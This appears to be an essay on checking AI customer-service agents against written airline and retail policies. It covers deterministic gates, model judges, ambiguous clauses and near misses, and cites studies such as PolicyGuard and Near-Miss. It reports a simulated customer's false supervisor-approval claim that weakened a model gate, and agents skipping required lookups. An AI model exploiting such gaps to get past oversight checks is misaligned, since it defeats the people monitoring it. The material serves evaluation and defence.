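| Clause | Fact: what happened | Law: what it means | Mixed: does it apply here? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make one tool call at a time, with no message alongside it | Contents of each agent turn | Little doubt | Count the calls, look for text | Code |
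| Use at most one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards, all from the customer's profile | Payment fields in the call; the profile | Little doubt | Count and look up | Code |
| The agent may cancel within 24 hours of booking | Booking time; time of the call | Is exactly 24 hours inside the limit? | Subtract and compare | Owner for the boundary, then code |
| The agent may cancel a "business flight" | Cabin now; cabin when booked | Which cabin counts? | Compare with "business" | Owner, then code |
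| The agent may cancel if insurance covers the reason | Insurance field; the reason, in conversation | How far do "health" and "weather" reach? | Does this reason qualify? | Code if there is no insurance; otherwise a judge, or a person for hard cases |
| Transfer the customer if they have flown any portion of "the flight" | Flight dates and statuses | The whole reservation, or one segment? | Look for a flown segment | Owner, then code |
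| Do not change the flights on a basic economy ticket | Cabin; flights before and after | Does upgrading the cabin first lift the ban? | Compare the fields | Owner, then code |
| List the details and obtain an explicit "yes" before updating the database | Messages before the call | Does a cancellation count as an update? | Did the customer agree to what the agent then did? | Owner, then a model extracts the details and reply, and code compares them with the call |
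| Do not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks | Messages from both sides | Is a complaint a request? | Did a request come before the offer? | Owner, then a model finds the two messages and code compares their order |
| Give no subjective recommendations or comments | The agent's words | What separates opinion from information? | Is this remark an opinion? | Model judge |
| Transfer to a human only if the agent cannot handle the request | The request; the transfer call | Does "cannot" include requests the policy forbids? | Was this request beyond the agent's powers? | Owner, then a judge; code for the fixed transfer message |

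Only the rules on tool calls and payment can be coded as written. Most of the others use typed fields and simple arithmetic, but their meaning is unclear until the policy's owner clarifies it, which could be done in a sentence. A minority of clauses need a judge every time, and their share would be smaller if the table included the rest of the policy's numerical rules.

Splitting a clause this way also shows which part of it needs a model judge. Sharma and colleagues built AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses models to judge traces against them. In one airline trace, a customer asked the agent to cancel two duplicate reservations. The agent did so and received a perfect score on the benchmark. AgentPex found four turns in which the agent had sent the customer text together with a tool call. It also flagged subjective phrasing, including the agent's comment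 that the customer's itinerary "now makes more sense".

The tool used a model for both findings, but only the one about the itinerary comment requires judgment. Code can detect text beside a tool call by checking whether two parts of a message are both non-empty. People could reasonably disagree about the itinerary comment, because removing two overlapping flights arguably does make an itinerary more sensible, and the agent could have meant the comment as a plain description. A compliance score that counts both findings as violations therefore combines a definite violation with a debatable one.

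Changing the software around the agent can also move a clause into a different category. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) finds that simple devices such as validating a tool's inputs, hard-coding the user's confirmation and using fixed templates for replies can enforce many policy requirements. For example, the airline's booking system could show the cancellation details and a confirm button. The customer's agreement would then be a typed field that the agent cannot write, and code could check it. If the system fills in those details from the same arguments that it passes to the tool, nobody has to compare what the agent listed with what it did. This is less flexible, since the customer can no longer just type "go ahead", but it is probably worthwhile for irreversible actions.

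### Letting a model do the sorting

Sorting clauses requires judgment about text, so a model is a natural choice for the task. Rhodes tested this on 832 *predicates*, single conditions taken from rules. Four models labelled each predicate as either checkable by a fixed procedure or requiring judgment. They agreed almost perfectly on collections where the answer was obvious, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99. On text from the EU's AI Act and an American financial regulator, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

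The results on an agent's own operating rules are more worrying. Twenty-four of the 73 predicates from a deployed credit agent needed judgment, and GPT-4o labelled 71% of those 24 as suitable for code. It had made that mistake only 1% of the time on the regulatory text. The other three models also made it more often on the agent's rules, at rates from 29% to 62%. A later reasoning model, which Rhodes added afterwards, made it 92% of the time. Rhodes argues that such rules read as mechanical because they mention field names, as the consent rule does.

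Taking a vote doesn't solve the problem when the models share a bias. When all four agreed that code could check one of the agent's rules, they were right 83% of the time, but 67% of the agent's rules were suitable for code to begin with. The sample is small, and the correct labels came from how the agent's developers graded each rule. Rules graded by both code and judgment counted as needing judgment, which inflates the error rates. When Rhodes counted those rules as suitable for code, only four rules that needed judgment remained, and GPT-4o was still wrong on three of them.

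Sending a clause that needs judgment to code is also a hard mistake to notice afterwards, because the code returns a definite verdict without testing what the clause requires, and nobody has a reason to look again. Rhodes gives the example of a duty to disclose *material* conflicts of interest, where a simple check would approve any disclosure that mentions a conflict. If a clause that code could settle goes to a judge instead, the company pays for an unnecessary model call.

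Rhodes is mainly concerned with firms that face thousands of regulators' rules and have no time to sort them by hand. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counts only 43 requirements in the τ²-bench airline policy, few enough for a person to sort in an afternoon. A model can still propose a first draft, as long as somebody reviews every clause it assigns to code.

### Where the court analogy bends

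Sorting clauses determines who makes the first decision, so it is closer to the division of work in a jury trial than to standards of review, which govern how a decision is re-examined. In a jury trial, the judge explains what the law means, and the jury finds the facts and applies the law to them. In a compliance check, the policy's owner takes the judge's role by deciding what a clause means, and code or a model takes the jury's. Deference matters only when a person or a stronger model reviews that first verdict.

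The comparison with courts also fails because the hard questions differ. The bankruptcy judge in *Lakeridge* had to work out from testimony why Rabkin bought the claim and how close he was to Bartlett. An airline's system recorded the booking time, the cabin and the insurance as they happened, so the facts are often the easiest part of the verdict to establish. A second reader can also see the same trace as the first, which weakens one of the main reasons for deferring to the first reader.

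Whether a question is one of fact or law doesn't determine whether code or a model should answer it. The customer's reason for cancelling is a fact, but code can't read it. Whether a booking falls within 24 hours is a mixed question, and code answers it correctly once somebody has fixed the boundary. A model is a poor choice for questions of law because different models may settle the same doubt differently. Cao compares this to a circuit split, in which American appeal courts in different regions interpret the same statute differently. Judges have to work with an unclear statute until a higher court or the legislature acts, but an airline can rewrite an unclear sentence in its own policy.

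The meaning of a clause also determines which facts anyone needs to find. In the running case, the customer claims to have approval already. EvalScope's *tau2 bench*, a documentation page for a benchmarking tool, reproduces a similar task in which the customer says she was told she didn't need insurance. An earlier assurance is not one of the policy's grounds for cancelling, so nobody has to find out whether either claim is true, even though the log may not record the conversations. If the airline wanted such promises to count, it would have to add a fifth ground and somewhere to record them.

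### Whether a gate may depend on a model

Some engineers think a language model should never decide whether an agent's action goes ahead. Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026) adopts this position for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, which intercepts agents' actions before they take effect. (An ADR is an architecture decision record, a short note of a design choice and the reasons for it.) The toolkit allows or denies each action by evaluating rules written in fixed formats or in languages designed for access rules.

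Microsoft favors fixed rules for gates, the checks that run at the moment of decision, because they return the same answer every time, so engineers can test them and auditors can reconstruct what happened. Fixed rules run in under a millisecond, whereas a model-based guard adds tens to hundreds of milliseconds. They also don't depend on the wording of a prompt or the availability of an outside service. Microsoft accepts that these rules leave no room for a nuanced reading of open text at the gate. People do that reading at other stages, for example when they draft the policy or review the results of a trial run. Because the position applies only to gates, a company can still use a model judge on finished traces.

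Another argument for mechanical checks is that customers can try to influence a model that reads their messages. Kang and colleagues tested a gate that reads the whole conversation on 24 airline tasks in which the agent should refuse, counting a task as a success only if the agent got all four attempts right. With the gate, the agent succeeded on all 24 tasks, but on only 21 when the simulated customer falsely claimed a supervisor's approval, as in the running case. Without a gate it succeeded on 18, with or without the false claim, so the gate still helped. But a check on booking time, cabin and insurance doesn't read the customer's messages, so the claim can't affect it.

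The case against Microsoft's position starts from the fact that consistent answers can be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which favours explicit rules, says of its own system that "determinism is not the same as correctness". For example, a rule that leaves out the customer's confirmation will be wrong in the same way every time.

Kang and colleagues turn this into a small theorem. Let *A* be the tool call that the agent is about to make, *H* the history before it, and *p*(*H*, *A*) the probability that the call complies given both. A guard that sees only *A* has to give the same score to identical calls, whatever came before them. If its error is the average squared difference between its score and the truth, then its best possible error exceeds that of a guard with the full history by

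E[Var(*p*(*H*, *A*) | *A*)],

which is the average amount by which the probability of compliance varies among histories that end in the same call. Suppose that half of all identical cancellation calls follow a clear "yes" and half follow no confirmation, and that nothing else matters. Then *p* is 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest. The best that the guard can do is to answer 0.5 every time, with an error of 0.25, while a guard that knows the history could have an error of zero. More computation on the call won't help, because the information isn't there.

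The paper counts 29 of the 43 airline requirements as dependent on the dialogue or on earlier tool calls. It also compares its gate with ToolGuard, which uses generated Python code and cannot read the conversation. The figures below show the share of 50 airline tasks that each agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

| Agent | No gate | Code gate (ToolGuard) | Model gate (PolicyGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|
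| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The code gate made two of the three agents less reliable, mostly because it blocked legitimate changes. One task is worth two percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table could be chance. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues hid the dialogue from a model gate and changed nothing else. On tasks that required a database change, the agent's success rate fell from 26% to zero in 104 attempts.

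That last result shows that the gate lacked information, whichever kind of checker it used, so it is weaker evidence for model judges than the table suggests. Code that reads the whole trace could see the earlier tool calls, and a confirm button would also give it the customer's answer. Some of the 29 requirements would then move back to code. Microsoft's rule is easiest to defend for companies willing to rebuild their software this way.

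If the company doesn't, a model can extract the customer's answer and code can apply the policy rule to it. Whether this satisfies Microsoft's rule is debatable, because the code is deterministic but its output depends on the value the model extracted. An auditor could reproduce the decision from that value without being able to show that the value was right.

Some clauses are hard for code to check because their terms are vague, even when every message is available. Bhat and colleagues distinguish deterministic rules, fuzzy rules and informal guidelines. In the airline policy, the limit of one travel certificate would be a deterministic rule, and the ban on subjective comments would be a fuzzy one. The telecom policy's instruction to "try your best" before transferring a customer is closer to a guideline. Bhat and colleagues have a model write code for the fuzzy rules too, which runs during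 the task, instead of giving those rules to a model judge.

One of their benchmarks supplies only vague descriptions of bad behaviour, such as "calling tools before obtaining the necessary information". Code generated from those descriptions raised the safety score from 49% to 58%, but it also made the agent less helpful on requests it could have met safely, because the code blocked too much. A program needs a definite list of what information counts as "necessary". The policy didn't include one, so the model that wrote the code had to choose.

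## Settling what an unclear clause means before anything is checked

Different models can read an unclear clause differently, and even a single model may change its reading between attempts. In the running case, the airline's four grounds for cancelling look like the only circumstances in which a customer may cancel. But the policy elsewhere describes travel insurance as giving a right to a refund, so perhaps the list only limits refunds, and customers who meet none of the grounds may still cancel without getting their money back. Cao found that on the same airline task, GPT-5 wrote in one attempt that the policy didn't let it cancel, and in another that the conditions applied to "cancellation for a refund". On the second reading, the agent in the running case broke the policy only if the customer got money back.

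Another clause lets the agent give a customer with a delayed flight a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". Agents mostly concluded that a customer who keeps the reservation gets no certificate, but under the benchmark's answer key that customer still gets one. On the two tasks that depend on this point, three models succeeded once in 24 attempts.

Cao counted seven airline tasks that depend on unclear wording. The models passed 37% of their attempts at these and 51% of their attempts at the rest, and their results on each of the seven also varied more between attempts. Seven tasks is a small sample, and they may be harder for other reasons. But GPT-5, the best of the three models on the other tasks, had the largest drop in pass rate on these, which would be unexpected if the tasks were simply harder.

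### Why the policy's owner should decide, and only once

Settling an unclear clause one case at a time can produce contradictory rulings, as Sierra's repairs to the benchmark show. The policy doesn't say whether a basic economy customer may get around the ban on changing flights by upgrading first. According to Cao, the current release allows this on one task and refuses it on another. The maintainers had edited the instructions for each task but left the policy unchanged. An airline that worked this way would give two customers opposite answers to the same request. In the benchmark, the next person to write a task would have to guess which answer to follow.

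One added sentence in the policy would settle both tasks and any later ones. The policy's owner is the right person to write it, because she knows what the clause is for, is responsible for the consequences of getting it wrong, and can change the text that the agent reads. A model judge has none of these advantages, and the company will eventually replace it with a new model that may interpret the clause differently without anyone having chosen the change.

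Courts would call the meaning of an unclear clause a question of law, so the policy's owner should decide it *de novo*. If a model judge has read the clause one way 10,000 times, that record helps estimate how many verdicts a ruling would change, but it is not a reason to keep the reading.

### One clause and two violation rates

The airline agent must list the details of a change and obtain an explicit "yes" before it updates the database. Suppose it lists two duplicate reservations, the customer says "yes", and the agent cancels both. The second cancellation breaks the policy if every change needs its own "yes", but neither does if one "yes" covers everything the agent just listed.

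Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) counted violations under both readings in *NOMOS*, a system that turns written policies into gates. Without a gate, their airline agent made 353 state-changing calls, of which 66.3% broke the policy on the stricter reading and 36.8% on the more permissive one. The agent's behaviour was identical, so about 104 calls changed from violations to compliant calls only because the readings differ on what "yes" covers. In retail, switching from the stricter to the more permissive reading lowered the violation rate from 30.8% to 13.6%.

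The choice of reading changes some conclusions but not others. With the gate in place, the airline rate was 2.6% on both readings, so the gate clearly helped. Yu and colleagues also measured the share of retail episodes that passed the benchmark without any violation. The gate raised that share by 6.8 percentage points on the stricter reading but by only 0.7 points on the permissive one, and the smaller increase could easily be chance.

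They also had a model judge review a sample of their checker's verdicts, and the two disagreed on 77 calls. Of these disagreements, 24 were about how many changes one "yes" covers, and another 19 were about whether the agent had to list the details first, which the checker didn't test. Two sentences from the policy's owner clarifying these two points would have resolved more than half of the disagreements.

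Yu and colleagues think the wording favours a separate "yes" for each change. Separate approvals also have a practical benefit, because an agent that keeps retrying on one approval can drift away from what the customer approved. But a customer who has just agreed to two cancellations would probably find a second question tiresome. An airline can reasonably choose either reading, as long as everyone who reports a violation rate uses the same one.

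### How often judges disagree about a written rule

The confirmation clause might be unusually awkward, so it helps to look at disagreement across a longer document. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, using OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. Five OpenAI models answered a sample of these requests. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then read the whole spec and decided whether each answer complied.

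Across 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5%, and Gemini flagged 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on between 67.5% and 76.8% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but handles more than two raters, was 0.42. These requests were deliberately difficult, so agreement on everyday ones is probably higher.

Zhang and colleagues read the disputed cases and found that most disagreements came from different readings of the spec rather than from a judge missing something. In one case, a user asked how a bank's loan algorithm works, and the model gave an invented teaching example. Claude passed the answer because it was educational, while o3 failed it for giving financial advice without a disclaimer. The spec's maintainers could settle this by stating whether teaching examples need a disclaimer.

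No judge was consistently the strictest. A company can adjust for a judge that is always a little harsh, but it can't easily adjust for one whose strictness depends on the request. Other studies do find steadier differences. In *SpecEval* (2025), gemini-2.0-flash was lenient across nearly every model and specification, while gpt-4.1 tended to be strict. In *BMMS* (2026), GPT-4o was judged to have broken a hard constraint in its developer's specification on 9, 14 or 17 of the same 40 test prompts, depending on the judge.

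Disagreement among the models that answer can also reveal weak clauses. Where the five OpenAI models' answers differed most, a majority of the judges faulted all five in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where the answers differed least. If five different answers all break the rules, the rules may allow no acceptable answer. An airline could run several models on the same requests and first review the clauses on which the models act differently.

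### Measuring disagreement rule by rule

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement on single rules and then tried to reduce it. They took 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and reworded each as an instruction. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations followed each rule.

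Their measure is *entropy*. For one conversation and one rule, it is

D = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*),

where *p*(*y*) is the share of judges who gave the verdict *y*. With five judges and yes-or-no verdicts, D is 0 when all agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two. Averaging over many conversations gives a score for the rule.

On 20 of the 56 rules, the five judges failed to agree unanimously in more than half of the conversations. On two rules, one of which required replies to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they failed to agree in over 85%. A single dissenter was enough to count as disagreement, and few companies write baggage rules this vague. Still, the judges saw the same wording and conversations, so the disagreement came from how they applied the rules.

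#### Telling the judges how to read

In their first remedy, He and colleagues gave the judges a strategy for reading the rules and left the rules unchanged. They adapted twelve such strategies from the principles that courts use to interpret statutes. A "narrow" reader keeps to the words, while a "broad" reader follows the purpose. If an airline moves a flight by nine hours, a narrow reader would say that the airline hasn't cancelled it, but a broad reader might say that it has, because the flight the customer bought no longer exists.

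They tested the strategies on the five rules the judges had disagreed about most, using 5,000 conversations and giving all five judges the same strategy each time. With no strategy, disagreement was at or near its highest on every rule. The effect of the strategies varied by rule. Many reduced disagreement on a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit. Without a strategy, all five judges favoured broad readings on average, though on some rules most of them favoured narrow ones.

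A line such as "read every clause narrowly" is therefore easy to add to a judge's prompt, but the owner would have to test it on each clause. It also can't settle some questions, such as whether "business flight" refers to the cabin booked or the current cabin, because both readings are equally literal.

#### Rewriting the rule

The second remedy changed the rule's wording. A single judge model simulated twelve readers by applying each strategy in turn. A smaller model received three conversations on which those readers had disagreed and proposed ten new versions of the rule. A program kept the version with the lowest average entropy and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the improvement became negligible. In a second method, He and colleagues trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it both for agreement among the readers and for staying close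 to the original text.

They tested the results on 5,000 conversations that they had kept out of the rewriting. The rules below are shortened.

| Original rule | Chosen revision | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, independence and property | Do not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
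| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |

Twelve readers would produce an entropy of 0.413 if one of them dissented in every conversation, and 0.033 if one dissented in about every twelfth conversation. The drop is a large improvement for a few changed words, although the twelve readers here are versions of one model and so are not independent.

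Three of the revisions turn a duty into a prohibition, which probably explains much of the improvement. For example, a reply with a cake recipe neither opposes torture nor condones it. A reader has to decide whether that silence satisfies the original rule, but it plainly satisfies the revised one. The revised rule also requires less, which He and colleagues acknowledge is a subtle change of meaning. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for each revision in the table, most of them saw no substantial change in meaning.

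He and colleagues also warn that readers can agree on a meaning the rule's author didn't intend. A model could get every judge to agree on "business flight" by rewriting it as "any flight now in business class", but the airline would then refund everyone who upgraded just to cancel. So a model can draft new wordings and measure how much each reduces disagreement, but the rule's owner has to choose among them.

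### When precision pays for itself

Making a clause precise takes work, and not every clause is worth it. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. A rule costs more to write, but a standard costs more to use, because people must predict what it requires before they act and a judge must work that out again afterwards. People also tend to comply better with rules, because it costs them less to find out what the rules require.

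Writing a rule takes extra work once but saves work each time somebody uses it. Kaplow (1997) concludes in *General Characteristics of Rules* that rules suit frequent, similar conduct, while standards suit conduct so varied that any one situation is rare. In his example, it makes sense to tell thousands of dry cleaners exactly how to dispose of their chemicals, but perhaps not to write instructions for a substance hardly anyone uses.

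The break-even point is easy to calculate. If a ruling costs *F*, and deciding one episode costs *s* under the open clause and *r* under the settled one, the ruling pays for itself after

*n* = *F* / (*s* − *r*)

episodes. Here are some invented costs. An owner and an engineer spend $810 of their time reading disputed episodes, writing the ruling and coding it. Before the ruling, each episode needs a model judge at $0.03, and a person reviews one in twenty at $5 each, which adds $0.25. Afterwards, code decides nearly everything for almost nothing, and a person sees one episode in 500, which costs $0.01 on average. The saving is $0.27 per episode, so the ruling breaks even after 3,000 episodes. If the clause comes up 100 times a day, that takes a month. If it comes up twice a month, it takes 125 years.

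Mistakes can cost more than checking does. Suppose a wrong verdict costs the airline $20 and the judge is wrong 2% of the time. If the new rule is wrong only 1% of the time, the saving rises to $0.47 per episode and the ruling breaks even after about 1,700 episodes. If the rule fits the cases badly and is wrong 4% of the time, the airline loses $0.13 per episode and never breaks even.

Owners often prefer to wait for more cases. Kaplow is sceptical when courts do this. A *precedent*, a decision that binds later courts, turns part of a standard into a rule, so the court eventually does the work of writing a rule anyway, but goes without its benefits until then. Waiting makes sense only if it brings useful information, and one more disputed cancellation often adds none. An owner can also revise a ruling later, although frequent revisions leave less time for each version to justify the effort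 of writing it.

### Making and recording a ruling

The work starts with collecting episodes in which the clause caused trouble, such as when two judges disagreed, a judge disagreed with code, or a customer complained. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes another way to find them, from content moderation. A model judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If its verdicts differ, the system sends the post to the people who write the policy, because its wording may need clarifying.

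Someone then has to remove the disputes that are not about meaning. In 30 of the 77 disagreements in Yu and colleagues' audit, the model judge was wrong about a fact that the trace settled, a mistake that no ruling on what a clause means would prevent. For example, it declared a booking made 23 hours earlier too old for the 24-hour rule.

For the rest, the owner writes her reading in a sentence or two, with an example on each side of the line and at least one close to it. She should copy the original clause in full, including its exceptions. *BMMS* gives cases in which a rule extracted from a longer specification kept its prohibition but lost the exemption at the end, which makes compliant behaviour look like a violation. An invented record for the confirmation clause might look like this:

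| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does one "yes" cover several changes? |
| Reading | It covers every change listed in the agent's message just before it, and nothing else |
| Kept | The agent lists two cancellations, the customer says "yes", and the agent makes both |
| Broken | The agent lists one cancellation, the customer says "yes", and the agent makes that one and another |
| Near the line | A listed call fails and the agent repeats it unchanged: kept |
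| Decided by | Head of customer policy, 1 December 2026 |
| In force | From 8 December 2026 |
| Old verdicts changed | 31 of 400 |

The settled interpretation must also appear in the policy that the agent sees. If only the checker has it, the agent will keep guessing what the clause means, and the checker will penalize wrong guesses.

The date shows which reading produced which verdict. Without it, a drop in the violation rate from 66% to 37% looks like an improvement in the agent when only the meaning of "yes" has changed. The engineer should also re-run old episodes under the new reading, so that figures from before and after the ruling are comparable. The re-run also tests the ruling. If the owner expected to change a handful of verdicts and a third of them change, she has probably written a broader ruling than she meant to.

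Whether the new verdicts should have consequences for past conduct is a separate question. Kaplow's work on changes in the law offers a sensible distinction. If regulators discover that a product was dangerous all along, there is a case for holding its makers responsible for past sales, but not if a chemical becomes harmful only because farmers have introduced a new crop. Similarly, an airline might compensate past customers if it finds that it had misapplied a clause from the start. If it has only changed its policy, the old decisions can stand, and the re-run is just for measurement.

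### Clauses that should stay open

He and colleagues treat disagreement between judges as a fault to remove. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that it often reflects real disagreement among reasonable people. If judges disagree about humanity's benefit in 85% of conversations, applying the rule requires them to make a moral choice. They call it *ambiguity collapse* when a model processes a term with several legitimate meanings and picks one, bypassing the debate through which people would normally settle the meaning. In their view, agreement between the judges might even be worse, because it would make one contestable reading look like the only correct one.

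This is a strong objection to letting models rewrite a policy until other models agree with it. It is weaker against a ruling by the airline's own staff, because people can see who made the decision and dispute it. Whether one "yes" covers two cancellations is also not a deep moral question. But the airline has an interest in the answer and its customers have no say in it, so the airline would be wise to publish rulings that affect them.

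Gur-Arieh and colleagues also distinguish *ambiguity*, where a term has several separate meanings, from *vagueness*, where it has one meaning with unclear boundaries. "Business flight" is ambiguous, so the owner can settle it by ruling which meaning applies. "Weather reason" is mostly vague, so borderline cases will still come up however carefully the owner defines it.

Retail returns have the same problem. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built 40 return requests around unclear points in Amazon's policy, which accepts items in "unused condition". A customer who puts up a tent in the garden to check it for holes has arguably used it, but a shop might well take it back. Four models reached different outcomes on the same requests, and each was more consistent with itself than with the others. Two people who listed the acceptable outcomes for ten of the requests also disagreed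 substantially. A rule that covered every product would be very long and most of it would never apply, so Kaplow would keep a standard here.

But an open clause can let irrelevant factors influence the decision. In the same experiment, simulated customers with extraverted or neurotic personalities got more favourable outcomes than agreeable ones, even though a customer's personality has no bearing on the condition of a tent. Borkakoty and colleagues note that human organisations have developed safeguards for discretion over decades, including escalation, audits and precedent, and that a model may have none of them.

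An owner can leave a clause open and still limit what the model judge may consider. She can list the relevant factors, exclude the customer's tone, and supply decided cases for comparison. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest asking a model whether a new case is more like an allowed example or a prohibited one, and why. They also point to judges in court who decide only the dispute in front of them and leave the larger question open. In the airline's insurance example, the owner could likewise rule that a doctor's letter advising against travel counts as a health reason, and leave the anxious customer's storm forecast to the model judge.

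## Writing mechanical checks over recorded facts

Once the policy's owner has settled a clause, an engineer can turn it into code. A mechanical check reads one tool call's arguments, the database as it stood just before the call, and everything earlier in the trace. It returns PASS, FAIL or REFER, where REFER sends the question to a model judge or a person. The same code can run as a gate before the call, or as an evaluation afterwards if the log keeps the old values. For example, after a cancellation, the current record may no longer show what the reservation looked like when the agent acted.

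### Five kinds of check

The simplest kind compares the *arguments* of a call with fixed limits or lists. The airline policy allows five passengers per reservation and accepts only payment methods from the customer's profile, so a check on bookings needs two lines:

```
FAIL if the call lists more than 5 passengers
FAIL if any payment id in the call is missing from the customer's profile
```

A *state precondition* asks whether the stored data permit the call. For a cancellation, the code takes the first line that applies:

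```
r = the reservation as stored just before the call
FAIL   if the customer has flown any part of r
PASS   if call time − booking time ≤ 24 hours
PASS   if the airline has cancelled a flight in r
PASS   if the cabin of r is "business"
REFER  if r has insurance
FAIL   otherwise
```

The running case reaches the last line and fails. The code follows two of the owner's rulings. It uses "≤", so a booking exactly 24 hours old is within the limit, and the business-class line checks the current cabin. If the owner had chosen the cabin originally booked, the code would need the reservation's history.

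A check on *order* asks whether something happened before the call:

```
FAIL unless an earlier tool result shows reservation r
FAIL unless the trace contains, in this order:
     the agent's list of details, the customer's "yes", the call
```

A model may have to recognize the list and the "yes", but code can compare their positions.

*Counts and running totals* cover limits that a single call can't show. The policy fixes compensation for a cancelled flight at $100 per passenger, and an agent could break that limit by sending the same certificate twice:

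```
total = certificates already sent for this flight + this one
FAIL if total > $100 × number of passengers
```

The last kind concerns *provenance*, or where a value came from:

```
FAIL unless the reservation id in the call appears in
     an earlier customer message or tool result
```

Checking that each id came from a recorded source catches an agent that invents or garbles one. The agent's own messages don't count as a source, since otherwise it could state a false id in one turn and rely on it in the next. Which other sources count depends on the fact. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) accepts the customer's messages as evidence of her choices and consent, but requires a tool result for anything that bears on eligibility. A customer's message can therefore establish which booking she wants to cancel, but the date she made it must come from a tool result.

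Several of these errors occur in ordinary episodes. *LEANGUARD* (2026) sorts forbidden tool calls into five categories, including malformed arguments, a wrong state and a missing earlier step, and reports instances of all five on τ²-bench.

### Correct outcomes without the required check

Suppose a customer truthfully says that she booked this morning, and the agent cancels without opening the reservation. The database ends up correct, so final-state scoring passes the episode. The state precondition passes too, and only the check that the agent read the reservation before cancelling fails. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *near miss*, because the same behaviour would have broken the policy if the customer had lied.

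Their method starts from guard code for each state-changing tool. The guard for cancellations, for instance, has to look up the reservation to compare its booking time with the clock. For every state-changing call in a finished episode, a program runs the guard and notes each lookup it makes. It then searches the earlier trace for that lookup or for another that returns the same information. In symbols, let *L*(*c*) be the lookups that the guard makes for call *c*, and *E*(ℓ) the set of lookups that would serve as well as ℓ. The agent acted without enough information if

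some ℓ in *L*(*c*) has no member of *E*(ℓ) before *c* in the trace,

and the call is a near miss if the final state was correct anyway.

Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models on 50 airline tasks, four times each. Near misses occurred in 8% to 17% of episodes with at least one state-changing call. GPT-5-chat had the fewest outright violations, in 12% of its episodes, but the highest near-miss rate. Comparing the models only on violations would therefore have favored the one that most often complied by luck.

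Agents most often skipped `get_flight_status`, the lookup that confirms a new flight is still available before the agent moves a customer onto it. The researchers had added this lookup and one other to the benchmark themselves, so the exact rates depend partly on that choice. The rates also depend on the search for equivalent lookups. One researcher labelled about 400 episodes by hand, and search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels perfectly. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex found every near miss, but more than half of its alarms were false because it missed lookups the agent had made.

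A check on the order of tool calls should accept any earlier lookup that supplied the required fact. In an airline episode described in *Soteria* (2026), the agent upgraded one reservation to business class, cancelled it and a second one, and got full marks. *Soteria* criticizes this partly because the agent never called a dedicated tool to check for flown flights. But the agent had retrieved reservation details earlier, and these may have shown the flight dates.

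Kang and colleagues counted near misses by call instead of by episode. With no safeguard, 25.4% of state-changing calls in the airline domain and 47.6% in retail were near misses. With PolicyGuard, the same team's earlier gate, the airline rate was higher, at 32.5%, and the retail rate was almost unchanged, at 47.3%. PolicyGuide lowered the rates to 15.6% and 34.7%. PolicyGuard acts only when the agent proposes a state-changing call. After each customer message, PolicyGuide compares the conversation with a map of the required steps and gives the agent the next one.

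The difference is largest in telecom support, where an agent diagnoses a fault, tells the customer what to try and checks whether it worked, often without changing any stored data. Two of the researchers wrote out the required order of events for 40 telecom tasks. The agent reached the right outcome by the right steps in 17.5% of episodes with no safeguard, 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 56.2% with PolicyGuide. Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect checker can guarantee that the agent follows the procedure only if it runs before every action that could be the first to break it. By their count, 54.0% of telecom requirements prescribe an ordered workflow, compared with 4.7% of airline requirements, so a check that runs only before calls that change stored data leaves less uncovered at an airline.

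A missing step is a violation only if a clause requires it. In the episode where the agent cancelled two duplicate reservations and got full marks, AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100. Sharma and colleagues report that one of the faults was failing to reopen the reservations to confirm the cancellations. That step came from a plan that a model had predicted for the task, and the airline policy does not require it. Reopening the record is sensible, but a compliance check that required it would fail agents that had followed the policy.

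Near misses matter less if a gate reads the booking time itself, because a customer who lies about it then gets nothing, whether or not the agent checked. Without such a gate, the near-miss rate roughly measures how exposed the airline is to customers who lie.

### Four gates written by hand

Someone who knows the policy can write the most important checks in an afternoon. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, did this for the airline domain. Each of their gates is a function

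*g*(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject},

which makes no model calls and changes nothing. A rejected call never reaches the tool, and the agent gets the reason and can try something else. One gate tests whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation. The others cover baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and writing to a record the agent hasn't read.

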